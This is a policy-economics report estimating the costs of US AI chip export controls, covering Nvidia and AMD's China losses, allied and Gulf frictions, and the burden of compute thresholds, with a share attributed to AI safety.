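Nvidia designed its H20 chip mainly for China and made it weak enough to satisfy the American export rules of the time. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that it would now need a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia (2025) reports that it had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It wrote off $4.5 billion for unsold stock and for parts it had agreed to buy, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. In April it had forecast a write-off of $5.5 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025).

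The lost sales add up to $10.5 billion. Adding the write-off would bring the total to $15 billion, but that would count some of the money twice, because Nvidia would have had to pay for the chips out of the revenue if the sales had gone ahead. Instead, it paid for many of them and earned nothing. If the stock and orders it wrote off were about what those sales needed, Nvidia was $10.5 billion worse off before tax.

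Nvidia saved little on production when it lost these sales, because it had already built the chips or ordered the parts. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, it told investors that the H20 had no market outside China and that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the stock. Much of the write-off was therefore a real cost, since factories had used silicon, memory and labour to make chips that hardly anyone could buy. Any compensation Nvidia paid suppliers for cancelled orders would be a transfer between companies.

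Much of this waste occurred because the rule took effect so suddenly. A few months' notice would have let Nvidia sell its inventory, but it would also have let Chinese companies hoard the chips that the US government wanted to keep from them.

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, wrote off about $800 million on its MI308 chip because of the same restrictions (AMD, 2025). For each company, the write-off equalled about a tenth of the quarter's revenue, but AMD had much less profit to absorb it. Nvidia still made an operating profit of $21.6 billion, while AMD made an operating loss of $134 million. Without the write-off, AMD would have made an operating profit of roughly $666 million. It recovered quickly, reporting quarterly revenue of $11.5 billion a year later, up 50%.

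### The licensed sales of 2026

In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip, which gave the company a chance to win back some of its Chinese business. By then Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimated that the new policy would allow exports of at most about a million chips, because the policy capped sales to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

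Actual sales were much smaller. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200. That would be about 90,000 chips if they were all H200s at the reported price. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

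The lost sales were small next to Nvidia's total revenue, which was $115.8 billion for the same quarter, up 103% from $57 billion a year earlier. At that rate, Nvidia takes in $2.4 billion in less than two days. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter without any sales of data-centre AI chips to China. That quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. Even after allowing for that, the forecast implies an increase of more than $5 billion, about twice what Nvidia was giving up in China.

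Nvidia grew rapidly under the controls but might have grown even faster without them. Before the rule of April 2025, it was on course to sell China $7.1 billion worth of H20 chips in one quarter and about $8 billion in the next. At that pace, it would have sold about $30 billion worth a year, equal to 6% to 7% of its latest annualized revenue. If Chinese demand had since doubled, as Nvidia's total revenue did, those sales would be about $60 billion a year. Both estimates assume that Beijing would have let Chinese companies keep buying.

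### When a refused chip finds another buyer

Nvidia loses little from a blocked sale if another buyer is waiting for the chip, and in 2026 many were. Making an advanced AI chip requires a processor from a leading-edge factory, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging process that joins them. IFP found that suppliers of all three had more orders than they could fill. The three large memory makers had sold out for the year, and one of them, Micron, said it could meet only half to two thirds of demand.

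IFP used memory to estimate how much Chinese orders would compete with American ones. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM, and a B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, needs eight of the same kind. If the supply of stacks is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American customers. Because a B200 is more than twice as fast, American customers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

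If Washington refuses to let Nvidia sell China 100,000 H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia loses $2.7 billion in revenue from that order. It could earn the same amount by selling 75,000 B200s at $36,000 each. At any higher B200 price, it would bring in more revenue than it would have from the Chinese order.

Nvidia has made this kind of switch. In early March 2026, after building about 250,000 H200s for China, it reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, and moved the capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips. It planned to restart a few weeks later. IFP treats the switch as direct evidence that chips for China compete with chips for Americans.

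The figure of 75,000 is a maximum because it assumes that memory makers cannot produce more of that kind of stack at any price. Nvidia might also get extra memory and factory time by outbidding other companies. The delays would then fall on customers of Google's or AMD's chips, or even on iPhone buyers.

The argument also fails for chips that already exist. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted them at the price offered to China. If nobody else bought them, blocking their export would cost Nvidia $18.9 billion at $27,000 each, and Nvidia would save nothing on production. But some large customers reportedly paid as little as $17,000 to $19,000 for an H200. If Americans bought the whole stock at $18,000 each, Nvidia would lose only $6.3 billion. The American buyers would gain from the discount, so the United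 States as a whole would lose less than that.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate from their own supply-chain data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China despite the controls. Chinese companies also rent chips in overseas data centres, which supply about 30% of their AI computing power, according to an analyst quoted by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*. The first buyers paid for these chips, so Nvidia lost fewer sales than its official figures for China suggest. The remote-access rule of November 2026 threatens the rental business, and Nanos and colleagues value the affected server trade through South-East Asia at about $11 billion or more in 2026. In a shortage, though, the owners should be able to sell many of those servers elsewhere.

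### If supply becomes plentiful

Shortages end when manufacturers build enough factories or demand falls. IFP expected new plants from two of the three big memory makers to reach mass production in 2027 at the earliest. Nvidia is also securing more supply, raising its purchase commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If demand then fell short, Nvidia would have more parts than American customers wanted, and each blocked Chinese order would cost it revenue.

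The table below gives figures for a million H200s, the most that IFP thought the January policy would allow. They would sell for $27 billion. At Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75%, which may be higher than its margin on these chips, the gross profit would be about $20 billion.

| Share of the parts that Nvidia could use for other customers | Profit lost if the United States blocks the sales |
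|---|---|
| All | About zero |
| Half | About $10 billion |
| None | About $20 billion |

The first row assumes that Nvidia earns as much from the other customers as it would have from China. The last row is closer to an ordinary market, where a company can make another unit for anyone willing to pay.

The last row is more relevant than it looks because the January policy requires exporters to certify that their sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. If BIS enforced this strictly, it would license only sales that displaced no American orders. Those are also the sales whose loss would hurt Nvidia most if the government later banned them.

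Chinese buyers lose out in either case. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the new limits on renting chips could make its next AI models take longer to train. When a chip goes to an American company instead of a Chinese one, the world loses however much more value the Chinese company would have got from it. Nobody has estimated this loss, but it could be large because buyers in China have fewer good alternatives.

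### Chinese rivals and research budgets

Nvidia may permanently lose customers in China. Jensen Huang says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. He has lobbied for years to sell more chips there, so he has a reason to stress the decline, but other estimates also show a steep one. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025 and predicted about 8% for 2026, with Huawei rising to around 50%. An analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia's share in 2025 was 55%. The gap between the two 2025 figures suggests that estimates of this market are not very reliable.

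For the world as a whole, most of Nvidia's loss is a transfer to Huawei. The world loses mainly because Chinese companies are using worse chips. AP reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures but lags behind Nvidia's best products in many areas. Chinese factories also cannot make enough chips. SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year.

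Because of these shortages, Huawei cannot immediately make more chips when it gets more orders. But over several years, a guaranteed market gives Chinese manufacturers a reason to build factories and software developers a reason to support their chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's hardware. If Chinese chips later compete with Nvidia's in other countries, the controls could reduce Nvidia's sales there too.

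Nvidia has not been short of money for research, although critics also worry that lost revenue leaves American companies with less to spend on it. In the quarter when Nvidia wrote off the H20 stock, it spent $4 billion on research and development, 47% more than a year earlier, and $14.1 billion on share buybacks. In the latest quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than two and a half times the whole H20 loss.

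Losing China could still reduce research, even at a company with plenty of cash. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells one million or two million, so a smaller market makes some projects less worthwhile. The effect is probably slight at present, because customers elsewhere are buying everything Nvidia can make. It would be larger for a smaller supplier, or for any chip company after the boom.

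### What happened to other American suppliers

The best evidence on these slower effects comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). It covers American companies whose Chinese customers the US government had placed on one of its export-control lists. An American supplier generally needs a licence to sell restricted goods to a company on the main list, and BIS usually refuses. The study compares the affected suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

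The first estimate is based on share prices. Between 2010 and 2022, 156 suppliers went through 250 such events. In the 20 days after a listing, their shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what movements in the wider market would predict. That comes to $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. The estimate is not very precise. Over a shorter period ending two days after the listing, the average fall was 2.7%, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 3.8%. For the same companies, that range would give a total of roughly $80 billion to $200 billion.

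The companies did worse than their peers over the next three years. Revenue fell by 8.6%, employment by 6.6%, and operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on or soon be listed themselves. The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in allied countries. Their spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, which the researchers take as a sign that the controls did little damage to long-term investment opportunities.

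In estimating the harm to revenue and jobs, the researchers left out 17 of the 156 cases because the customer's first listing was not the one that had hurt the supplier's shares most. This choice may exaggerate the harm, though they report similar but less precise results when they include those cases.

The $130 billion fall in share value is a one-off estimate of future losses, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. Adding it to lost annual sales would count the same money twice. Some of that money went to foreign suppliers, whose sales to the listed companies rose. The losses also reached ordinary savers, since Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in a later paper that American share funds holding the affected suppliers suffered.

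The figure is also a poor guide to AI chips. Most of the listed customers made telecommunications, transport or electronic equipment. The study also covers listings of particular companies, whereas the H20 rule restricted a type of chip. Typical suppliers in the study struggled to find new customers, while Nvidia already had customers waiting. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, a think-tank article, attributes the $130 billion to the American crackdown on advanced semiconductors, but most of the period the figure covers came before it.

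### Washington's share of the blame and Beijing's

The United States and China both kept Nvidia's chips out of the Chinese market, at different times. Up to 2025, American rules caused most of the lost sales. The rules barred Nvidia's best chips in 2022 and blocked the H20 in April 2025. By that autumn, H20 sales were "insignificant", according to Nvidia CFO Colette Kress, quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*.

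In 2026, Washington was willing to license H200s, but Beijing was urging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. At $27,000 each, those chips are worth about $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the latest quarter. Beijing therefore seems to have caused most of the fall in Nvidia's share from 2025 to 2026.

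Nvidia chose to halt sales in November, although it already had American licences and no rule required it to stop. The decision came days after Huang resigned as chief executive during a scandal that had raised national security concerns about the company's links to China. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones: "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Political pressure from Washington probably influenced the decision.

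Beijing's preference for domestic chips is partly a response to American controls. AP dates the rush for self-sufficiency to 2019, when the United States cut Huawei off from some of the most powerful chips. Crosignani and colleagues provide better evidence of cause and effect. They found that Chinese companies listed under the controls formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than unlisted companies did. Beijing encouraged both groups to buy Chinese, so the controls probably caused the difference. CEPA also cites a study linking American controls between 2007 and 2019 to more high-quality innovation by Chinese technology firms.

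Nobody can say how much Beijing would have favoured its own chipmakers if the United States had never restricted exports. It probably would have favoured them somewhat, since a government can want a domestic chip industry for the jobs and military benefits alone. American controls therefore account for less than the whole fall from 95% to 8%, but for more than the part of it that came before 2026.

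### How much to charge to AI safety

The premium for AI safety includes only the losses that the safety motive added, and the history of the controls suggests that these were small. Crosignani and colleagues describe why the United States listed three well-known Chinese companies, and none of the reasons involved a dangerous AI system. The United States accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran, SMIC of working with China's military-industrial complex, and the memory maker Jinhua of stealing secrets from Micron.

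The decision to sell H200 chips to China also suggests that the government wasn't acting out of fear of an AI catastrophe. President Trump agreed to the sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and the formal change in policy followed months of lobbying by Huang. A government that feared a catastrophe would have had less reason to make the chips part of a deal with China. It would also have worried about what American companies were doing with the better chips that the export controls let them buy in far larger numbers.

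Safety played some part, since the remote-access rule also cites the danger of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction. Attributing none of the 2025 losses to safety is defensible, and a tenth seems a generous upper limit, though both figures are judgements.

| Loss to chipmakers | Full amount | Charged to AI safety at 0% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales and the MI308 write-off in 2025 | $11.3 billion, once | $0 to $1.1 billion |
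| Chinese sales of $30 billion a year, when chips are scarce | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| The same sales when chips are plentiful, at a 70% margin | $21 billion a year | $0 to $2.1 billion a year |

The last two rows attribute all the lost sales to the United States. If Beijing would have kept out half of the chips anyway, the figures in the last row would halve. The first row leaves out AMD's lost sales because AMD's write-off does not include them.

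Even these small shares are significant compared with the other costs of compute governance. One percent of the 2025 loss is $113 million, so raising the safety share from 0% to 2% adds about $226 million, more than the government's high estimate of what cloud customer checks would cost for a year.

The safety share could also grow. If relations between the United States and China improved and the United States kept the controls only because it feared dangerous AI, the whole continuing loss would count toward the premium. That loss could be $21 billion a year if chips were plentiful and China allowed them to be imported.

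## Friction with allies and Gulf partners

Export controls also affect US allies and partners. If a company in Warsaw or Riyadh needs US permission to buy AI chips, it may have to wait, and its government may resent the requirement. Any such delay or resentment is hard to value in money and doesn't appear in chipmakers' accounts, but it affects partner countries whether or not AI ever causes a crisis.

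### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set how many AI chips almost every country could buy. It put 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, in a top tier with almost unrestricted access. About two dozen places, mostly countries under an American arms embargo such as China, Russia and Iran, were in a bottom tier that remained barred from buying the chips. The remaining 150 or so countries were in a middle tier with limits on their purchases.

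*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expresses the limits in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Each middle-tier country could have imported 49,901 H100 equivalents through 2027, at a cost of roughly $1.25 billion. This total covered the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Orders of up to 1,699 H100 equivalents needed no licence and did not count towards the total.

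Companies could apply to exceed the country limit. A middle-tier company could install up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 if it met strict security conditions, reduced its supply ties with China and satisfied four American government departments. A company from the United States or another top-tier country could get a single approval to build across the middle tier. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) explains that such a company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

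The country limits were fixed amounts of computing power, while chips keep getting faster. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s have the same computing power as about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. A country at its limit would have fallen behind developers in the top tier. According to CSIS, the rule was meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI.

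The middle tier grouped countries with little in common. It included Israel, India, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Yemen, as well as NATO members Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members reached the top tier, so the rule would have divided a market in which companies normally trade without internal borders. CSIS suspects that Washington left out allies whose export controls it did not trust to keep chips from reaching China.

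CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted after strongly supporting American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Partner governments joined the protests against the rule, and Washington dropped it in May 2025 before any country reached its limit. The rule's effects on partners were limited to some ill will and any plans they changed in the four months when they expected it to apply.

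### The arguments over the tiers

Brookings, another Washington think tank, argued that the rule would weaken the American lead in AI. It said the limits would reduce demand for American chips, raise prices in the middle tier and lead the affected countries to look for other supplies. It named Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE as capable of investing in alternatives, and expected some countries to form closer technology ties with China. It also pointed out that people use the same chips for graphics, large-scale data analysis and other work unrelated to AI, which the limits would also have slowed.

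CSIS worried more that countries would gradually move away from American technology than that they would openly defy the rule. Countries that had tolerated American controls aimed at China would now see that Washington could turn the same controls on them. A group of them might build a modest set of their own chips, models and data centres. They might also favour open models, because the rule controlled the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of advanced models trained on American chips but exempted published weights. China is the most prolific contributor to open models, so CSIS thought a rule meant to hold China back could make it more influential.

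Supporters of the rule saw it as an offer of conditional access. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in January 2025 that the changes would "cultivate secure ecosystems" for the responsible spread of AI. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries that accepted security conditions have large clusters of chips. The limits were also meant to make smuggling into China harder, because inspectors cannot follow every chip. CSIS explains that a smaller global surplus would have left fewer chips to smuggle.

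Defenders could add that the limits affected little of the existing industry. More than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and the other top-tier countries. CSIS argues that this overlooks countries whose plans depended on growth. Malaysia stood to lose most, since forecasters expected its data-centre capacity to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips.

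Some middle-tier countries would have gained. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule would have let them import limited numbers without a licence.

### How the Gulf states got their chips

After dropping the tiers, the Trump administration negotiated with the Gulf states one at a time. In May 2025, during the president's tour of the region, the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Hancock (2026) says in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that it will be the largest outside the United States. The campus will be centred on Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is developing with American partners. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, made its own plans with Nvidia and Elon Musk.

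The Commerce Department did not authorise these chip exports to G42 and Humain until November 2025, hours after President Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum. Each company could import up to 35,000 GB300s. Humain had said earlier that day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its authorisation covered about 6% of them.

In July 2026 the UAE gained much easier access to American AI chips than its neighbours. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and a list of American companies import AI chips without a licence. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help in a recent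 American military operation and Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion.

BIS also expected the upgrade to cut licence applications by about 50 a year, saving half an hour each, or $950 in total. That figure covers only the time needed to submit the form. It excludes legal advice and any loss from delays such as the six months between the UAE's announcement and G42's authorisation.

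Qatar followed on 23 November 2026. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promises to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. A third of the chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest are for American companies' data centres in the country.

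The table compares these numbers with the limits in the AI Diffusion Rule. This comparison is based on the assumption that all the Gulf chips are GB300s, so the real figures will be higher if buyers choose newer models.

| Limit or authorisation | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule: one middle-tier country, through 2027 | – | 50,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: one approved middle-tier company, by the end of 2027 | – | 320,000 |
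| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 133,000 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 133,000 |
| QAI, through 2028 | 100,000 | 379,000 |
| American companies in Qatar, through 2028 | 200,000 | 758,000 |

All the Gulf authorisations are far above the basic country limit. But G42's first authorisation was less than half of what an approved company could have had by the end of 2027 under the old AI Diffusion Rule. Everyone would also have known that rule's conditions in advance, while the Gulf states had to bargain for theirs.

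By July 2026, Gulf News had reported that a first batch of next-generation American chips had been delivered to the UAE. In October, Nvidia said its plans for the region had not changed despite the conflict with Iran (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the same month that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should start operating before the end of the year.

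Saudi Arabia seems to be further behind. In October 2026, Humain announced a project with Nvidia for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts. It was due to start in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. That is about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. If Stargate UAE needs a similar amount, its first 200 megawatts could run about 64,000 GPUs, and the 35,000 chips that Washington authorised for G42 in 2025 would use little more than half of that capacity.

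### Resentment or leverage

The Gulf agreements are better evidence of American leverage than of Gulf resentment. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, adds that the approval lapses automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Abu Dhabi probably would not have accepted such terms for its leading AI company unless it badly wanted the chips.

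Qatar accepted requirements on physical security, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and BIS will monitor whether data centres there comply. These conditions could have some value even without an AI crisis, because they make it harder for smugglers and spies to get at American technology.

The investment that accompanies the agreements is harder to value. The Commerce Department links its announcement to a 2025 economic partnership with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's annual economic output. Even if all that money arrives, little of it is a gift, because a Gulf fund that spends $1 billion on an American factory then owns a factory worth about $1 billion.

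The United States gains only from investment that would not otherwise have come, and only as far as that investment makes finance cheaper or workers more productive. If access to chips attracted an extra $100 billion, and American borrowers paid half a percentage point less for it than for other finance, the gain would be $500 million a year. These figures are invented, and the true gain could be much smaller, because Gulf states were already large investors in the United States before anyone restricted AI chips.

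Leverage can also fade if buyers doubt that Washington will keep its promises. After Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, Hancock reported concern that the upheaval would make American officials more reluctant to approve exports to the Gulf. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the existing deals rested on agreements between governments and would probably survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, but to focus more on compliance and make fewer grand announcements. Washington approved the Qatar deal five days after the article appeared, so the concern may have been exaggerated. Essaid (2026) suggests in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

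### Five countries that now need licences

Four months after the UAE's upgrade, the remote-access rule of November 2026 tightened controls on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to these countries unless the buyer is American-owned.

Buyers there had reason to expect no such requirement. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, except for chips meant for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Two months earlier, the administration had withdrawn its draft rule on worldwide chip permits. An investor who started a data centre in Malaysia relying on these decisions now needs a licence.

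The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the five countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would end up in China. It can add more countries after consulting within the government. It also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under American export rules for countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

The concern about smuggling had some basis. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials raided its subsidiary there and found unused server racks with no GPUs.

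The South-East Asian governments responded mildly. Singapore said it was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two Singaporean ministries issued a joint statement saying they were studying the details. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a transit point for chips bound for China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule might affect operations and investment.

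Two days after Washington announced its AI chip rule, Malaysia's government said that data centres must comply with it, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government was already checking with customs officials whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country.

Mild statements are weak evidence that these governments don't mind, because they depend on American chips and the rule threatens governments that seem uncooperative. The extra checks in Malaysia and Thailand show that Washington has influence, although local officials and companies have to carry them out.

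Brazil had less warning that it might be on such a list, since the smuggling allegations centred on South-East Asia. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported on 17 November that President Lula's government was assessing the effects. Queiroz (2026) notes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the rule could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and the private data centres that Brazil encourages through its Redata programme, though it is not a general embargo. Souza writes in *Data center no Brasil* that the larger issue is the computing power Brazil hopes to sell abroad, for example from the data centre in the state of Ceará owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company.

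### What a delayed data centre costs

In early December the five-country requirement was less than three weeks old, and operators were still working out how it would affect them. Serene Nah, who runs Digital Realty's data-centre business in Asia-Pacific, pointed out to reporters that the rule was only interim. Malaysia has the most at stake. CNA reports that nearly $100 billion has been invested in the country's data centres since 2021, and that analysts warn closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry's growth.

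Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre costs $1 billion to build, not counting the chips, and stands empty for three months while its owner waits for a licence. At 7% a year, the money tied up in the building would cost $17.5 million. The chips need not stand idle, since another buyer can take them.

CSIS forecasts about 1,750 megawatts of Malaysian capacity designed for the most advanced chips. If the same delay affected all of it, the cost would be roughly $306 million. The cost should be lower in practice, since American-owned operators do not need the licence and not every building would be ready at the same time. A refusal would be worse than a delay, because the owner might have to find another use for an expensive building designed for chips it could not get.

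The restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies could hurt Malaysia more. CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18% of the country's projected capacity. The exemption for recommender systems may spare some of that business. Malaysia loses little if ByteDance leaves and another customer takes the space. If a company builds its next data centre in Japan instead, Malaysia's loss is mostly a transfer to Japan, and the world loses only the extra cost of building and running it there.

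### Have partners turned to other suppliers?

Brookings' prediction that partners would look elsewhere was never properly tested, because the US government did not enforce the rule that prompted it. But two of the four countries Brookings named have since arranged to get more American chips. The UAE sought and received easier access, and Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its GPUs in Israel by 2030.

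The buyers may be unhappy despite these plans. Chinese factories couldn't meet demand at home, so a Gulf state that wanted to switch to Chinese chips in 2026 would have struggled to find enough. Resentment may affect purchases only once China has chips to spare. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article, describes South-East Asian countries as still facing a dilemma over whether to align their technology with the United States or China.

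Several partners are also building computing power under national control. Qatar has QAI, Saudi Arabia has Humain, and the Brazilian government wants its own supercomputer. Most of this would probably have happened without export controls. Oil and gas exporters have wanted other sources of income for decades, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export for the UAE. The Gulf programmes also rely heavily on American chips, so they do little to free those countries from Washington's control. A government paying more for a slower chip because no American official could block the sale would be better evidence that the controls were driving buyers away.

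The new checks in Malaysia and Thailand are easier to attribute to the controls. Customs officers would have little reason to look for AI chips bound for China if the United States did not restrict sales there.

Very little of this friction belongs in the premium for AI safety. The UAE's upgrade reflects military ties and investment, and the five-country requirement is mainly meant to stop chips reaching China. Both would probably exist even if nobody feared an AI catastrophe. The AI Diffusion Rule was more closely tied to safety, since approved companies would have had to protect model weights from theft and notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model. But it too was largely about China, so only part of the annoyance it caused in Warsaw, New Delhi and other capitals in early 2025 counts towards the premium. Nobody has measured that annoyance, though it may make those governments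 less willing to help when Washington next wants their support on trade or defence.

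## The burden of compute thresholds on academic and start-up research

Compute thresholds affect whoever trains the models, which could include university groups and start-ups, while chip controls and customer checks mainly affect companies that sell or rent out computing power. The general thresholds governments have set so far cover hardly any university groups or start-ups, because a training run large enough to reach them costs many millions of dollars. These groups could still lose out if a threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, or if the rules change what cloud companies and large developers offer them.

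### How developers count operations

For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of the largest known models.

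Another method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. When a developer publishes none of these details, Epoch AI often has to infer the compute from the model's test scores. In its own checks, those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Developers know their own figures, so this uncertainty mostly affects people who build on others' models.

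*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that there is also no agreed standard for which operations count. Most estimates cover only the final "pre-training" run, in which a model acquires its general knowledge, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Two developers could therefore do the same work and report different totals.

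### What crossing a threshold involves

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
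| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish information about the model, report critical safety incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

California reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European law applies its 10^25 threshold regardless of revenue, but it exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. A university group that publishes a paper about its model can probably rely on that exemption, but a start-up that sells access to its model cannot.

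In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry out the 2023 order and published an estimate of the paperwork involved (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions about security, ownership of the model and safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped training such models would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS never finalized the rule.

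BIS expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, it would take each about 333 hours a year. At $118 an hour, the rate BIS assumed for a manager in its cloud proposal, that is about $39,000 a year per company and $590,000 in total. The estimate covers answering the survey, but not carrying out the safety tests.

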